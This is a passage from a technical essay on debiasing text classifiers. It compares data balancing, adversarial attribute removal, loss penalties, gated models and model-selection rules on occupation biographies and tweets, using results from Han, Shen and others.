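Equalizing the total number of women and men changes little, because the data already contain nearly as many women as men. Female nurses would still far outnumber male nurses.

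Weighting the biographies so that men and women count equally within each occupation addresses this directly. Each male nurse gets a weight of 12,316 / (2 × 1,127) = 5.46, and each female nurse gets a weight of 12,316 / (2 × 11,189) = 0.55. Each group then counts as 6,158 nurses, and the total weight of nurses stays at 12,316.

Making the cells equal also gives every occupation the same total weight. A female rapper's biography then counts almost 480 times as much as a male professor's, so the model trains on data very unlike the test data.

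Han and colleagues propose equal-opportunity weighting, which adjusts only the weights of the positive class. Each member of that class gets the weight n_y / (G · n_yg), and everyone else keeps a weight of 1. In the earlier example with 40 qualified men and 20 qualified women, each qualified man would get 60 / (2 × 40) = 0.75 and each qualified woman 60 / (2 × 20) = 1.5. With 28 occupations, each occupation serves as the positive class in turn, so the rule becomes the same as weighting groups equally within each label.

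Down-sampling, which means deleting examples, can achieve the same balance but may waste a lot of data. There are only 183 male dietitians, so balancing that occupation leaves 366 of its 2,567 biographies, or 14%. Keeping the occupations in their original proportions then requires cutting every other occupation to 14% as well, which reduces the training set from 257,000 biographies to 37,000. Using the same number of biographies for every combination of occupation and gender removes even more, because there are only 88 female rappers. Each combination is then limited to 88 biographies, which leaves about 5,000 in total.

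Han and colleagues point out in *Systematic Evaluation* that the problem grows with the number of attributes, because each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. If one group has no examples, down-sampling every group to the same size leaves an empty training set.

### Why weighting brings true positive rates closer

For male nurses, the average loss is

L = −(1/n_yg) · Σ log p

where p is the probability the model gives to "nurse" for each of them. The quantity e^(−L) is the geometric mean of those probabilities. The true positive rate is the share of male nurses for whom "nurse" gets the highest probability of any occupation. The two usually rise together, so Han and colleagues use the loss as a stand-in for the true positive rate, which gradient descent can't optimise directly.

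Suppose a change to the model would lower the average loss for female nurses by 0.1 and raise it for male nurses by 0.5. Women are 91% of nurses in the original data, so the average loss over all nurses would fall by about 0.046, and training moves the model towards the change. If the two groups count equally, the average would rise by 0.2, and training moves the model away from it.

This doesn't guarantee equal rates, however, because the objective averages the two groups' losses without penalizing the difference between them. Losses of 0.1 and 0.5 have the same average as 0.3 and 0.3. If men's biographies are harder to classify, a gap can remain even with balanced weights.

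### Balancing against the adversary

Han and colleagues trained a small network on top of a frozen BERT encoder. For each method, they chose settings that gave a small gap while keeping accuracy above a threshold, and averaged five runs. The gap is the root mean square over all 28 occupations. These are the results for balancing alone, with accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points:

| Goal | Weighting: accuracy | Weighting: gap | Down-sampling: accuracy | Down-sampling: gap |
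|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 82.3 | 16.0 | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Equal group totals | 82.3 | 15.6 | 82.1 | 15.9 |
| Equal groups within each label | 75.7 | 13.9 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| Equal cells | 74.7 | 7.4 | 66.1 | 10.9 |

Down-sampling produced the best-known result in the paper, an accuracy of 79.4% with a gap of 9.7. Weighting towards the same balance did worse on both measures, although it kept seven times as many biographies. Tuning may partly explain this odd result, since the weighted model's learning rate was 100 times lower than the plain model's.

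Weighting towards equal cells left the smallest gap but lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. The drop is partly due to how accuracy is calculated, because professors make up about 30% of the test biographies and this method gives them very little weight in training. Accuracy might look better if every occupation counted equally.

The next table compares balancing with methods that remove the protected attribute. On the tweets, where that attribute is race, both sentiment labels are equally common, so making all label-group cells equal in size is the same as making the groups equal within each label. Times are relative to the plain model, which took 16 minutes on the biographies and 35 seconds on the tweets.

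| Method | Biography accuracy | Biography gap | Time | Tweet accuracy | Tweet gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 16.0 | 1.0 | 71.6 | 31.0 | 1.0 |
| One adversary | 81.1 | 12.7 | 1.3 | 74.3 | 22.2 | 36.1 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 81.1 | 12.6 | 2.4 | 74.5 | 18.5 | 109.4 |
| Linear projection | 70.5 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 68.5 | 33.8 | 14.0 |
| Down-sampling within each label | 79.4 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 71.9 | 23.2 | 0.5 |
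| Weighting towards equal cells | 74.7 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 74.0 | 21.5 | 1.0 |

On the biographies, down-sampling reduced the gap about twice as much as the adversary did, but it also lowered accuracy more. On the tweets, weighting roughly matched a single adversary, and three diverse adversaries did better than both. Accuracy on the tweets rose with most methods because the training data are skewed and the test data are balanced, so a model that relies less on race makes fewer mistakes.

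The clearest advantage of balancing was speed. On the tweets, each pass of the main model came with 60 passes of adversary training, so one adversary took about 21 minutes and three took over an hour. The speed difference was much smaller on the biographies.

Part of balancing's lead in fairness came from tuning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *fairlib*, a software library by largely the same research group, ran the methods again with a more careful search for good settings:

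| Method | Biography accuracy | Biography gap | Tweet accuracy | Tweet gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 14.9 | 72.3 | 38.8 |
| Balancing | 83.8 | 9.5 | 75.4 | 12.3 |
| One adversary | 81.7 | 9.3 | 75.6 | 10.7 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 81.9 | 9.4 | 75.6 | 9.6 |
| Linear projection | 82.3 | 11.4 | 73.3 | 14.4 |

On the biographies, the adversary now left the same gap as balancing, within the variation between runs, and on the tweets it left a slightly smaller gap than balancing did. Linear projection improved most, and no longer lost any accuracy on the biographies. Balancing still led by two points in accuracy there, and was the only method that clearly improved both accuracy and fairness over the plain model.

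I would therefore try balancing first when attribute labels are available, because it takes few resources and works about as well as adversarial removal. The evidence that it is fairer is weak, and the gap is noisy because the test data contain only about 34 female rappers.

Han and colleagues report that combining the two approaches works better than either alone, but their numbers are more mixed. Adding diverse adversaries to down-sampling cut the gap from 23.2 to 14.3 points on the tweets but did not reduce it on the biographies, where it was 9.9 points instead of 9.7.

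### Distance to the optimum

When one method is more accurate and another is fairer, some rule has to decide which is better. Han and colleagues use a score called distance to the optimum, calculated as follows:

1. Subtract the gap from 100 to get a fairness score.
2. Divide accuracy by the best accuracy of any method in the comparison, and fairness by the best fairness. Call the results a and f.
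3. Compute √((1 − a)² + (1 − f)²). Lower is better.

For the three diverse adversaries on tweets, a = 74.5/74.9 = 0.995 and f = 81.5/92.9 = 0.877, so the distance is 0.123. A distance of zero would mean matching both the most accurate method and the fairest one, which may be impossible for any real method.

Models with nearly the same score can differ greatly in accuracy and fairness. In the comparison of balancing methods on biographies, the plain model scores 0.093, with an accuracy of 82.3% and a gap of 16.0. Weighting towards equal cells scores 0.092, with an accuracy of 74.7% and a gap of 7.4. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues acknowledge that the score assumes no preference between accuracy and fairness.

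The score also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. The plain model's score worsens from 0.093 to 0.110 in the paper's larger comparison, which includes a method with a gap of 5.6, though the model is unchanged. Changing the methods compared can also reverse a ranking. In the small comparison, weighting towards equal group totals (0.089) beats weighting towards equal cells (0.092). By my calculation, it would lose in the large one, with 0.106 against 0.095.

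Scores from different papers are not comparable either. Shen and colleagues measure each model's distance from 100% accuracy and a gap of zero, which gives their plain biography model a score of 0.23. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) skips the division in step 2 and uses its own reference values.

Another problem is that each method can produce many models, depending on how strongly it debiases, and the score describes only one. *Fair Enough* compares linear projection and three kinds of adversary on biographies, using seven rules for choosing a model from each. Every method came first under at least one rule. Linear projection came first when each method was represented by its most accurate model, and the label-aware adversary came first when each was represented by its model with the smallest distance. Han and colleagues suggest measuring the area under the whole curve of accuracy against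 fairness instead. The three adversaries were close by that measure, at 43.6 to 44.5, and linear projection was behind at 39.8.

### Bias from balanced data

The most serious objection to balancing is that it covers only the features someone has labelled. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of photographs of people cooking. Even if half of the cooks are men, children may appear in many of the pictures, and more often with women than with men. If the children are not labelled, the dataset cannot be balanced to correct this, and a model that uses children as a clue to cooking will predict "cooking" too often for women.

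Wang and colleagues tested this on two image collections, one labelled with objects and one with actions. They trained an attacker to guess the gender of the person in a picture from the model's predictions. They trained a second attacker to guess it from the true labels, after adding random errors until the labels were only as accurate as the model. They call the difference between the two attackers' accuracies "bias amplification". The table gives bias amplification in percentage points, along with the model's F1 score.

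| Training | Objects: amplification | Objects: F1 | Actions: amplification | Actions: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 9.9 | 53.8 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| Balanced data | 10.4 | 42.9 | 21.6 | 33.9 |
| Original data, with adversary | 4.6 | 52.5 | 6.6 | 37.9 |
| Balanced data, with adversary | 2.5 | 39.0 | 4.6 | 30.4 |

Balancing did not reduce amplification, while training with an adversary on the original data more than halved it with little loss in performance. Using both gave the lowest amplification but poor F1, partly because balancing the object dataset cut the training set from 22,826 images to 6,156.

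This is good evidence that balanced labels don't remove gender from a model's predictions, but the amount of amplification is harder to interpret. The first attacker received the model's raw scores for every label, while the second received only a yes or no for each. Raw scores carry more information, so some of the difference would probably appear even if the model's final decisions treated men and women alike. The measure also differs from the true positive rate gap, which balancing did reduce on the biographies.

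The problem also occurs in text, in a milder form. Weighting the tweets to perfect balance still left a gap of 21.5 points. When Han and colleagues went slightly past balance, so that the previously overrepresented group made up 40% of each label, the gap fell to 11.3 points with no loss of accuracy. For biographies, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that men and women may describe themselves differently or specialise in different parts of an occupation. Any such differences would remain even if the data had equal numbers of male and female nurses.

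Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, treat the question more generally. They describe a task by a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and derive conditions under which balancing the data produces a fair model. Balancing often does not remove just the unwanted dependence, and it can interfere with other remedies such as regularisation, which penalises overly complex models. They recommend working out the causal graph before balancing the data.

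### Using the attribute as an input

Han and colleagues also tried the opposite of removal. Their gated model receives the person's group as an input. It has one encoder E for everybody and an additional encoder E_g for each group, and the prediction layer C combines the two:

ŷ = C(E(x), E_g(x))

The shared encoder can learn what a text means regardless of who wrote it, and the group encoders can learn how usage differs between groups, for example between two varieties of English. However, the model may use the group as a shortcut for predicting the label. The balanced rows in this table use weighting for the tweets and down-sampling for the biographies.

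| Model | Needs the group at prediction | Tweet accuracy | Tweet gap | Biography accuracy | Biography gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | no | 71.6 | 31.0 | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Plain, balanced data | no | 74.0 | 21.5 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| Gated | yes | 64.8 | 65.2 | 82.4 | 19.2 |
| Gated, balanced data | yes | 74.9 | 13.8 | 79.4 | 9.2 |
| Gated, tuned mixture | yes | 73.5 | 7.1 | 80.5 | 11.1 |
| Gated, equal mixture | no | 72.7 | 30.2 | 80.8 | 11.6 |

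Without balancing, the gated model's gap on tweets doubled to 65.2 points. With balanced data, the group no longer predicted the label, and the gap fell to 13.8 points, well below the gap from balancing alone. A plain model with more weights than the gated one had a gap of 20.9 points on the same balanced data, so size doesn't explain the improvement. On the biographies, the improvement was only half a point.

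The mixture rows report results for the gated model trained on unbalanced data, with only its prediction step changed. The model blends the encoders of both groups instead of using only the encoder for a person's own group. Han and colleagues tuned the blend for each group on development data. On the tweets, the best blend drew 64% from the opposite group's encoder for one group and 99% for the other. The model therefore treated authors mostly as members of the opposite group, which offset the skew it had learned.

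Such a model can give two people with identical biographies different predictions because one is a man and the other a woman. An employer that may not lawfully consider gender in a decision can't use the model this way, even if it narrows the gap. Many organisations also don't have data on gender.

The equal mixture weights the two group encoders equally for everyone, so the model needs no group label to make a prediction. On the biographies it worked fairly well, with a gap of 11.6 points and accuracy close to that of adversarial training in the same paper. On the tweets it lost nearly all of the benefit, with a gap of 30.2 points compared with 31.0 for the plain model. Training the group encoders still requires a group label for every example, as balancing does.

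## Eight debiasing methods tested while the training mix changes

Most of the comparisons so far used one training mix per task. The tweets usually had an 80 to 20 skew between sentiment and group, and the biographies had the proportions found on the web. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han and colleagues changed the training mix step by step to see which methods still worked.

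They kept the test set fixed throughout. If it had changed too, a wider gap between groups might not have meant a less fair model, because fairness measures can shift with the data. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) reports that equal opportunity is more sensitive to the balance of labels than a comparison of accuracy between groups.

### From skewed to balanced to reversed

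Let P be the share of each combination of label and group in the original data, and Q its share in a balanced version. The new training mix is

P′ = (1 − α)P + αQ

At α = 0 the mix is the original one, and at α = 1 it is balanced. Above 1, the skew reverses. About 90% of the nurses in the biographies are women, so if Q has equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, their share becomes (1 − α) · 90% + α · 50%:

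| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women among nurses | 90% | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| Women among surgeons | 15% | 32.5% | 50% | 85% |

This version leaves the size of each occupation unchanged. A second version moves towards giving each of the 56 combinations of occupation and gender an equal share of the data, about 1.8%. When α is above 1, this second version can produce negative shares, which Han and colleagues set to zero before rescaling the rest.

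As a side effect, that rule removes all professors from the training data at α = 1.25. Male professors are 16.4% of the original data, so their share would be −0.25 · 16.4% + 1.25 · 1.8%, or about −1.9%. The share of female professors would also be negative. Professors make up about 30% of the test biographies, so no model trained on this data can be more than about 70% accurate.

### Penalties on unequal losses

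Five of the eight methods are familiar: down-sampling within each label, weighting towards equal cells, a single adversary, diverse adversaries and linear projection. The other three compare the model's losses for different groups during training. FairBatch changes how often training draws examples from each group, depending on how well the model is doing on them. The remaining two add a penalty to the task loss:

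- Within labels: λ · Σ |L_yg − L_y|
- Across labels: λ · Σ |L_yg − L|

L_yg is the average loss for people with label y in group g, L_y is the average for everyone with that label, and L is the average for the whole dataset. Suppose the loss is 0.2 for both male and female nurses, 1.0 for both male and female rappers, and 0.3 overall. The first penalty is zero because gender makes no difference to the loss. The second is 1.6λ because it also penalizes differences in loss between occupations.

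All the models used a frozen pretrained encoder with two trainable layers on top.

### Four experiments on tweets

The tweet task was again to predict positive or negative sentiment, with African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE) as the two groups. The test set had equal numbers in all four cells. These are example training mixes from the four experiments, in per cent:

| What varied | Positive, AAE | Positive, SAE | Negative, AAE | Negative, SAE |
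|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-group skew, labels balanced | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Labels, no label-group skew | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Label-group skew, 90% positive tweets | 18 | 72 | 8 | 2 |
| Labels, 90% label-group skew | 18 | 2 | 8 | 72 |

In the first experiment, the AAE share of the positive tweets ranged from 20% to 80%. The plain model's accuracy and fairness both varied greatly. Linear projection was also sensitive to the skew, while the other seven methods gave similar results throughout. At 80%, the usual mix for this dataset, the results were as follows, with the gap in percentage points:

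| Method | Accuracy | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 39.2 |
| Linear projection | 73.2 | 18.0 |
| Weighting towards equal cells | 76.0 | 13.8 |
| Down-sampling within each label | 75.9 | 13.1 |
| Penalty across labels | 75.6 | 10.2 |
| Diverse adversaries | 75.7 | 10.1 |
| One adversary | 75.1 | 9.6 |
| FairBatch | 75.0 | 9.5 |
| Penalty within labels | 75.1 | 9.3 |

The second experiment varied the share of positive tweets from 20% to 80%, with both groups equally common within each label. Every model, including the plain one, had a gap of roughly 10 to 18 points. Uneven labels alone therefore did little to make the models unfair, but they affected the accuracy of most methods, except weighting and the penalty across labels.

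The third experiment combined the two problems. Han and colleagues kept 90% of the tweets positive and varied the AAE share of the positive tweets from 10% to 90%. Weighting and the penalty across labels again had the best accuracy and the best combined score. The gap stayed steady for these two methods and for down-sampling, but varied with the skew for the other methods, including both adversarial ones.

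The fourth experiment fixed the label-group skew at 90% and varied the share of positive tweets. The same two methods did best. This time the gap stayed fairly steady for all but the plain model and linear projection.

Only weighting and the penalty across labels correct for uneven labels as well as uneven groups. This correction helps on the test set, where half of the tweets are positive, because a model trained on 90% positive tweets will tend to predict "positive" too often there. If the test set were also 90% positive, the correction could lower accuracy, as weighting did on the biographies.

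### Twenty-eight occupations

The methods ranked differently on the biographies, where the two adversarial methods performed best when Han and colleagues varied only the share of women within each occupation. The gap stayed fairly steady for every debiasing method except linear projection, even when the skew was reversed. Accuracy was also similar, except for down-sampling, which discards much of the training data. The penalty across labels did worse than the penalty within labels because it also corrected for the sizes of the occupations.

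As the training mix moved towards equal cells, fairness improved up to α = 1, but accuracy did not. Beyond that point, the plain model became less fair and accuracy dropped sharply. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to training on reversed label proportions. The loss of professors from the training data probably explains much of it. The penalty across labels did best when both occupations and genders were uneven.

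Balancing the training sets also involved a lot of repetition. Each set had 30,000 biographies, sampled with replacement. At α = 0, about 10 of these were of female rappers. When every combination of occupation and gender had an equal share, about 536 were, but the original data have only 88, so each of those 88 appeared about six times on average.

### Scores for Facebook posts

The last task was regression, predicting a number instead of a class. Two annotators had rated 2,883 Facebook posts from 1 to 9 for positivity, and the model predicted each post's average rating. Han and colleagues measured performance by the correlation between predicted and actual scores, and unfairness by the difference between the correlations for male and female authors. For methods that need class labels, they grouped the scores into bins, such as the lowest quarter.

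The plain model had a correlation of 0.634 and a gap of 0.148. Linear projection raised the correlation to 0.705 and reduced the gap to 0.115. Han and colleagues suggest that a simple linear method suits such a small dataset and that the deeper methods overfit.

They also conclude that existing methods can substantially improve fairness in regression, but only linear projection did so in this comparison. The other six methods had gaps between 0.142 and 0.153, so they were about as unfair as the plain model. A single adversary raised the correlation to 0.694 but reduced the gap by only 0.006. Its better combined score came almost entirely from more accurate predictions.

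### Why adversaries did well on occupations and worse on tweets

A standard adversary never uses the task label. It predicts the person's gender or group, whether the task has 28 occupations or two sentiments. The loss penalties, however, have to compare losses across 56 combinations of occupation and gender. A random batch of 1,024 biographies from the original data contains 0.35 female rappers on average, so most batches provide no estimate of the loss for that combination. Because a standard adversary ignores the label, it also works on regression without dividing the labels into bins.

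Adversaries are at a disadvantage because equal opportunity compares men and women with the same label, whereas adversarial training is meant to hide gender across all occupations together. Han and colleagues give this as the reason adversaries did worse than other methods on the tweets. But in their own tweet results at the usual 80% skew, diverse adversaries had the best combined score. The disadvantage appeared when the labels were also uneven. The label-aware adversary described earlier addresses the problem, but it needs discrete labels and enough examples of each.

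Uneven groups can also weaken the adversary. When 90% of the tweets are positive and AAE makes up 10% of the positive tweets and 90% of the negative ones, 82% of all the tweets are in SAE. An adversary can be right 82% of the time by always guessing SAE, and it has few examples to learn anything better from. The encoder removes only the clues its adversary has found, so more of them remain when the adversary is poor. Han and colleagues infer this from the debiased models' results in the third and fourth experiments. They don't report how well the adversary predicted each group, and the steady gaps in the fourth experiment fit the explanation less well.

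More recent evidence comes from photographs of faces. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, trained models to predict whether annotators had labelled a face attractive, with gender as the protected attribute. They then repeated the training with one gender cut to 5% of the data. The figures are demographic parity gaps in percentage points:

| Method | Original mix | 95/5 mix |
|---|---|---|
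| None | 52.8 | 54.0 |
| Adversary | 45.9 | 52.3 |
| Penalty on dependence between prediction and gender | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| FairSplit | 18.3 | 18.2 |

When the training mix changed, the adversary lost most of its modest benefit, while the penalty and FairSplit did not. FairSplit separates the representation into a part used for prediction and a part that collects information about gender. Shkabrii and colleagues kept each method's settings from the original mix, so retuning λ might have helped the adversary.

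In *FairLangProc*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) compared eight debiasing methods on text using BERT. None of the methods used an adversary, and the training mix stayed the same throughout.

### When a cell is nearly empty

Resampling and weighting have the opposite weakness. They work well with a few large cells and fail when one cell has hardly any examples. In the mix with 82% SAE, the smallest cell is negative tweets in SAE, which make up 1% of the data. If there are 100 tweets in total, the cells contain 81, 9, 9 and 1, and the remedies work out like this:

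- Down-sampling within each label keeps one negative tweet from each group. To preserve the 90 to 10 ratio of labels, it can keep only 18 positive tweets, so 80 of the 100 are lost.
- Up-sampling every cell to the size of the largest produces 324 tweets, a quarter of which are copies of the same one.
- Weighting towards equal cells gives that tweet 81 times the weight of a positive tweet in SAE. Any peculiarity in its wording then has a large effect on the model.

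If the last tweet disappears, down-sampling leaves nothing, up-sampling has nothing to copy, and computing the weight requires dividing by zero. The Facebook posts are also rated for emotional intensity, and down-sampling reduced the correlation for these ratings from 0.63 to zero. Han and colleagues blame very uneven groups, which is a little surprising because men wrote 51% of the posts. The unevenness must have come from how the scores were distributed across bins.

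FairBatch also needs examples of every combination of group and label. It stopped with an error on the biographies at α = 1.75 and α = 2, probably because, based on the published counts, the formula leaves male nurses but no female nurses in the training data once α reaches 1.75. An adversary needs examples of each gender, but not in every occupation.

### Fairer at 40% than at 50%

In the first tweet experiment, the plain model was fairer when AAE made up 40% of the positive tweets than when it made up 50%, which conflicts with the idea that balanced data are the fairest. The same pattern appeared in the earlier weighting experiments, so it is unlikely to be just noise.

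Equal counts stop the model from learning that one group's tweets are usually positive, but they don't correct associations learned elsewhere. For instance, the frozen encoder may have learned in pretraining to link features of AAE with certain emotions. One group's tweets may also be harder to classify. A slight skew in the other direction could offset either problem. Han and colleagues take the result as evidence that the training labels are not the only source of bias, but they don't test where the rest comes from.

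Balance is therefore a sensible starting point, but the best ratio has to come from measuring the gap on separate data. *Fair for a few* (2025) proposes a grid search over different proportions of labels and groups. The search does not allow mixes that make the previously disadvantaged group more likely than the other to have the favourable label. Applied to the tweets, that rule would exclude the 40% mix.

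Later results also show that balancing does not reliably help. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) varied the weight of each group in logistic regression and found that balanced sampling does not necessarily give fairer models than ordinary sampling. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) studied hate-speech detection and found that balancing groups and classes reduced bias in 58% of cases on one dataset and 75% on another. Another method in that study reduced religious bias in every model on one dataset but in only one model on the other, so testing on a single dataset can be misleading.

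### Choosing λ and when to stop

The results for adversaries also depend on how researchers choose the final model. Han and colleagues tried 60 settings of λ between 0.001 and 1,000. They stopped training after five passes through the data without improvement, and chose the model with the smallest distance to the optimum, the score that combines accuracy and fairness.

This search probably made the tuned methods look steadier than they would be in practice. At λ = 0.001 the adversary has almost no effect, so the search can select a nearly plain model when debiasing does harm. Down-sampling and weighting had no setting like this. For the tweets, the development data used to choose λ were also perfectly balanced, like the test data. A company whose training data are skewed would usually have equally skewed development data.

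The best λ also varies between tasks. Shkabrii and colleagues chose 2 for census income and 0.2 for the faces. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) found no settings that were fair or unfair on every dataset.

Stopping training earlier or later can change who benefits. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues compare two plain models with the same settings and random seed, one after five passes through the biographies and the other after nine. For DJs, the nine-pass model treated people from richer and poorer countries about equally, but not men and women. The five-pass model had gaps on both attributes but recognised more DJs overall, so it isn't obvious which model is fairer.

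The same paper's full results show how much the selection rule matters. Each table cell gives accuracy in per cent, then the gap in percentage points. The groups combine gender with the wealth of the person's country.

| Rule for choosing the model | Linear projection | One adversary | Label-aware adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 81.4 / 37.6 | 81.5 / 40.5 | 81.3 / 41.4 |
| Highest accuracy with fairness at least 5 points better than the plain model's | 53.8 / 25.0 | 71.5 / 32.7 | 70.4 / 26.1 |
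| Smallest distance to the optimum | 81.4 / 37.6 | 64.6 / 16.3 | 69.7 / 21.2 |
| Smallest gap | 29.8 / 0.0 | 51.6 / 9.8 | 37.9 / 1.0 |

A single adversary has a gap of 10 to 40 points, depending on the rule. Linear projection looks best under the first rule because it has the smallest gap and all three methods are about equally accurate. Under the last rule, it reaches a gap of zero with an accuracy of 29.8%. This is almost exactly the share of professors in the data, so the model may be classifying everyone as a professor.

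The area under the trade-off curve doesn't depend on a selection rule. Han and colleagues also suggest a partial area, which leaves out useless models by counting only those above a minimum accuracy or fairness. But someone who deploys a system still has to pick one model. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* makes the choice explicit by giving the gap a weight. For some weights, the best choice is the earlier model with only 28.7% accuracy on the biographies.

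Recent papers still use different rules for selecting a model. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) picks the model with the smallest average of two fairness gaps among those that keep 95% of the plain model's accuracy. Shkabrii and colleagues also use a 95% limit, but apply it to average precision and minimise the parity gap. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) uses the area under the trade-off curve for its own method and one rival, but uses loss for two other rivals.

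The plain model needs careful tuning as well. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) used more than 10,000 GPU hours to compare methods on seven image datasets, tuning each method separately on each dataset. Many debiasing methods did not reliably beat a well-tuned plain model. LAFTR, the adversarial method from the insurance experiment, improved accuracy for both groups on three of the seven datasets. RandAugment, which randomly alters the training images and was not designed for fairness, did so on all seven.

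They also checked whether the models' advantages on validation data held up on test data. They sorted each selected model by whether it helped both groups, helped one at the other's expense or harmed both. LAFTR and resampling each stayed in the same category on test data for only three of the seven datasets.

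## Does hiding the attribute make outcomes equal?

Researchers usually remove a protected attribute from a representation to make decisions fairer. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes representational fairness, where an attacker cannot read the attribute from the representation, from empirical fairness, where the model performs equally well for each group.

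Hiding the attribute does not guarantee equal outcomes, or vice versa. In the earlier hiring example, one model accepted the 30 best men and 30 women at random. If the representation is a single bit recording whether the person was accepted, an attacker can only guess the person's gender. But the model accepted 30 of the 40 qualified men and, on average, only 6 of the 20 qualified women.

Now suppose the representation consists of two numbers, one for whether the person is qualified and one for gender. An attacker can always read gender from the second number, but a prediction layer that uses only the first makes no mistakes for anyone.

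### Leakage and error gaps in the same models

Shen and colleagues measured both properties in the same models, using the skewed tweets and the biographies. They trained a small network on the output of frozen encoders, then used a neural attacker to test whether race or gender could be predicted from the network's last hidden layer.

They compared an ordinary model, five existing debiasing methods and two methods of their own. Theirs use contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing pairs of texts. The loss is

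L_task + α · L_label − β · L_group

L_label is low when texts with the same task label have similar representations, and L_group is low when texts from the same group do. L_group has a minus sign, so training mixes the groups. One version mixes them across all texts, and the other within each label.

| Method | Tweet gap | Attacker's accuracy on race | Biography gap | Attacker's accuracy on gender |
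|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 87.9 | 14.9 | 98.0 |
| Linear projection | 14.4 | 86.7 | 11.4 | 97.6 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 9.6 | 78.8 | 9.4 | 88.6 |
| FairBatch | 9.4 | 88.4 | 10.5 | 98.0 |
| Penalty on unequal losses | 9.9 | 85.7 | 11.6 | 97.2 |
| Gated model, balanced data | 9.9 | 100.0 | 9.6 | 100.0 |
| Contrastive, all texts | 11.9 | 54.2 | 15.7 | 76.3 |
| Contrastive, within labels | 15.9 | 80.1 | 14.8 | 84.9 |

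The gated model receives the person's group as an input, so the attacker always identifies it correctly, but the model's gaps between groups are among the smallest. FairBatch cut the gap on the tweets by three quarters without hiding race at all. The contrastive method that mixes all texts hid the attributes best, but its gap on the biographies was no smaller than the ordinary model's. Only the adversaries clearly improved both the hiding of the attribute and the gap on both tasks.

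Shen and colleagues grouped the methods into five families, fitted a normal distribution to each method's five runs and drew 20,000 samples from each family. They report a correlation between representational and empirical fairness of 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. The sampling gives each family equal weight but adds no evidence. Across the eight averages in the table, the plain correlation is 0.10 for the tweets and −0.58 for the biographies. With only eight points, neither is reliably different from zero. The study therefore gives no reason to use leakage as a measure of fairness, but it can't rule out a moderate link in either direction.

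It also mostly compares degrees of partial hiding, because even the lowest attacker accuracy on the biographies was 76.3%. Shen and colleagues note that a better attacker might recover more.

The researchers suspect that contrastive learning struggles with many classes. In tests with fewer occupations, the version that mixes all texts was competitive on fairness when there were two, but the contrastive methods had the worst trade-off between accuracy and fairness when there were eight.

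### Stereotyped associations and unequal performance

People also confuse stereotypes in a language model with unequal performance. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue that a model's association bias can be independent of how well it works for members of a group. They use "association bias" to mean the way a model encodes words that refer to the group, such as a stronger link between "he" and "doctor" than between "she" and "doctor".

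Their thought experiment has four groups of people, from the north, east, west and south. Each group uses four words equally often: one positive, one neutral, one negative, and the name of another region, always as a complaint. For example, southerners use "northern" this way, and northerners use "eastern". A sentiment classifier trained on these texts learns that all four region names are negative.

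Suppose a developer removes a sentiment classifier's negative association with the word "northern" to be fair to northerners. Only southerners use the word, so the classifier works no better for northerners and loses its clue to the sentiment of southerners' texts that contain it. Cabello and colleagues conclude that the change would make the model less fair to southerners.

Removing an association between a word and a group helps the group only if its members use the word more often than other people do, or use it differently. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption and give several counterexamples from earlier research. Democrats on Twitter mention Trump and the Republican Party more than Republicans do, and the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a Chinese social media user is a young woman. The assumption does hold for reclaimed slurs, which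 the target group uses with a different meaning.

Cabello and colleagues also measured the association between gender and 60 occupations in 13 pretrained language models, using three different measures. To measure the performance gap, they compared how often a model's first guess for a missing word matched the word chosen by men and by women. RoBERTa-base was among the most biased models on one association measure but had a performance gap of only 0.14 points. DistilBERT was much less biased on the same measure but had the largest gap, 1.63 points.

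They report only the signs of the correlations. The correlations between the size of the performance gap and the size of each association measure, calculated from their published figures, are −0.04, 0.19 and −0.03. These values fit their argument, although a weak correlation would be hard to detect with 13 models and such small gaps.

The argument applies less to CVs and biographies because they describe the person being judged. A woman's biography usually contains "she", so the in-group affinity assumption holds almost automatically. That may be why deleting gendered words did shrink the gaps in *Bias in Bios*.

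### Fewer false alarms on African American English

In one abuse detection study, removing the attribute reduced a specific harm. Classifiers often flag harmless tweets in African American English as abusive, partly because the human annotators made the same mistake. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained an adversary to predict whether a tweet was in this dialect.

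They first trained a recurrent encoder and classifier in the ordinary way. They then alternated between training the adversary and training the encoder and classifier to minimise

α · L_task + (1 − α) · L(adversary's prediction, 0.5)

The second term, like the entropy term in the Adversarial Scrubber, is lowest when the adversary gives each dialect group a probability of 50%. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which put most of the weight on hiding the dialect.

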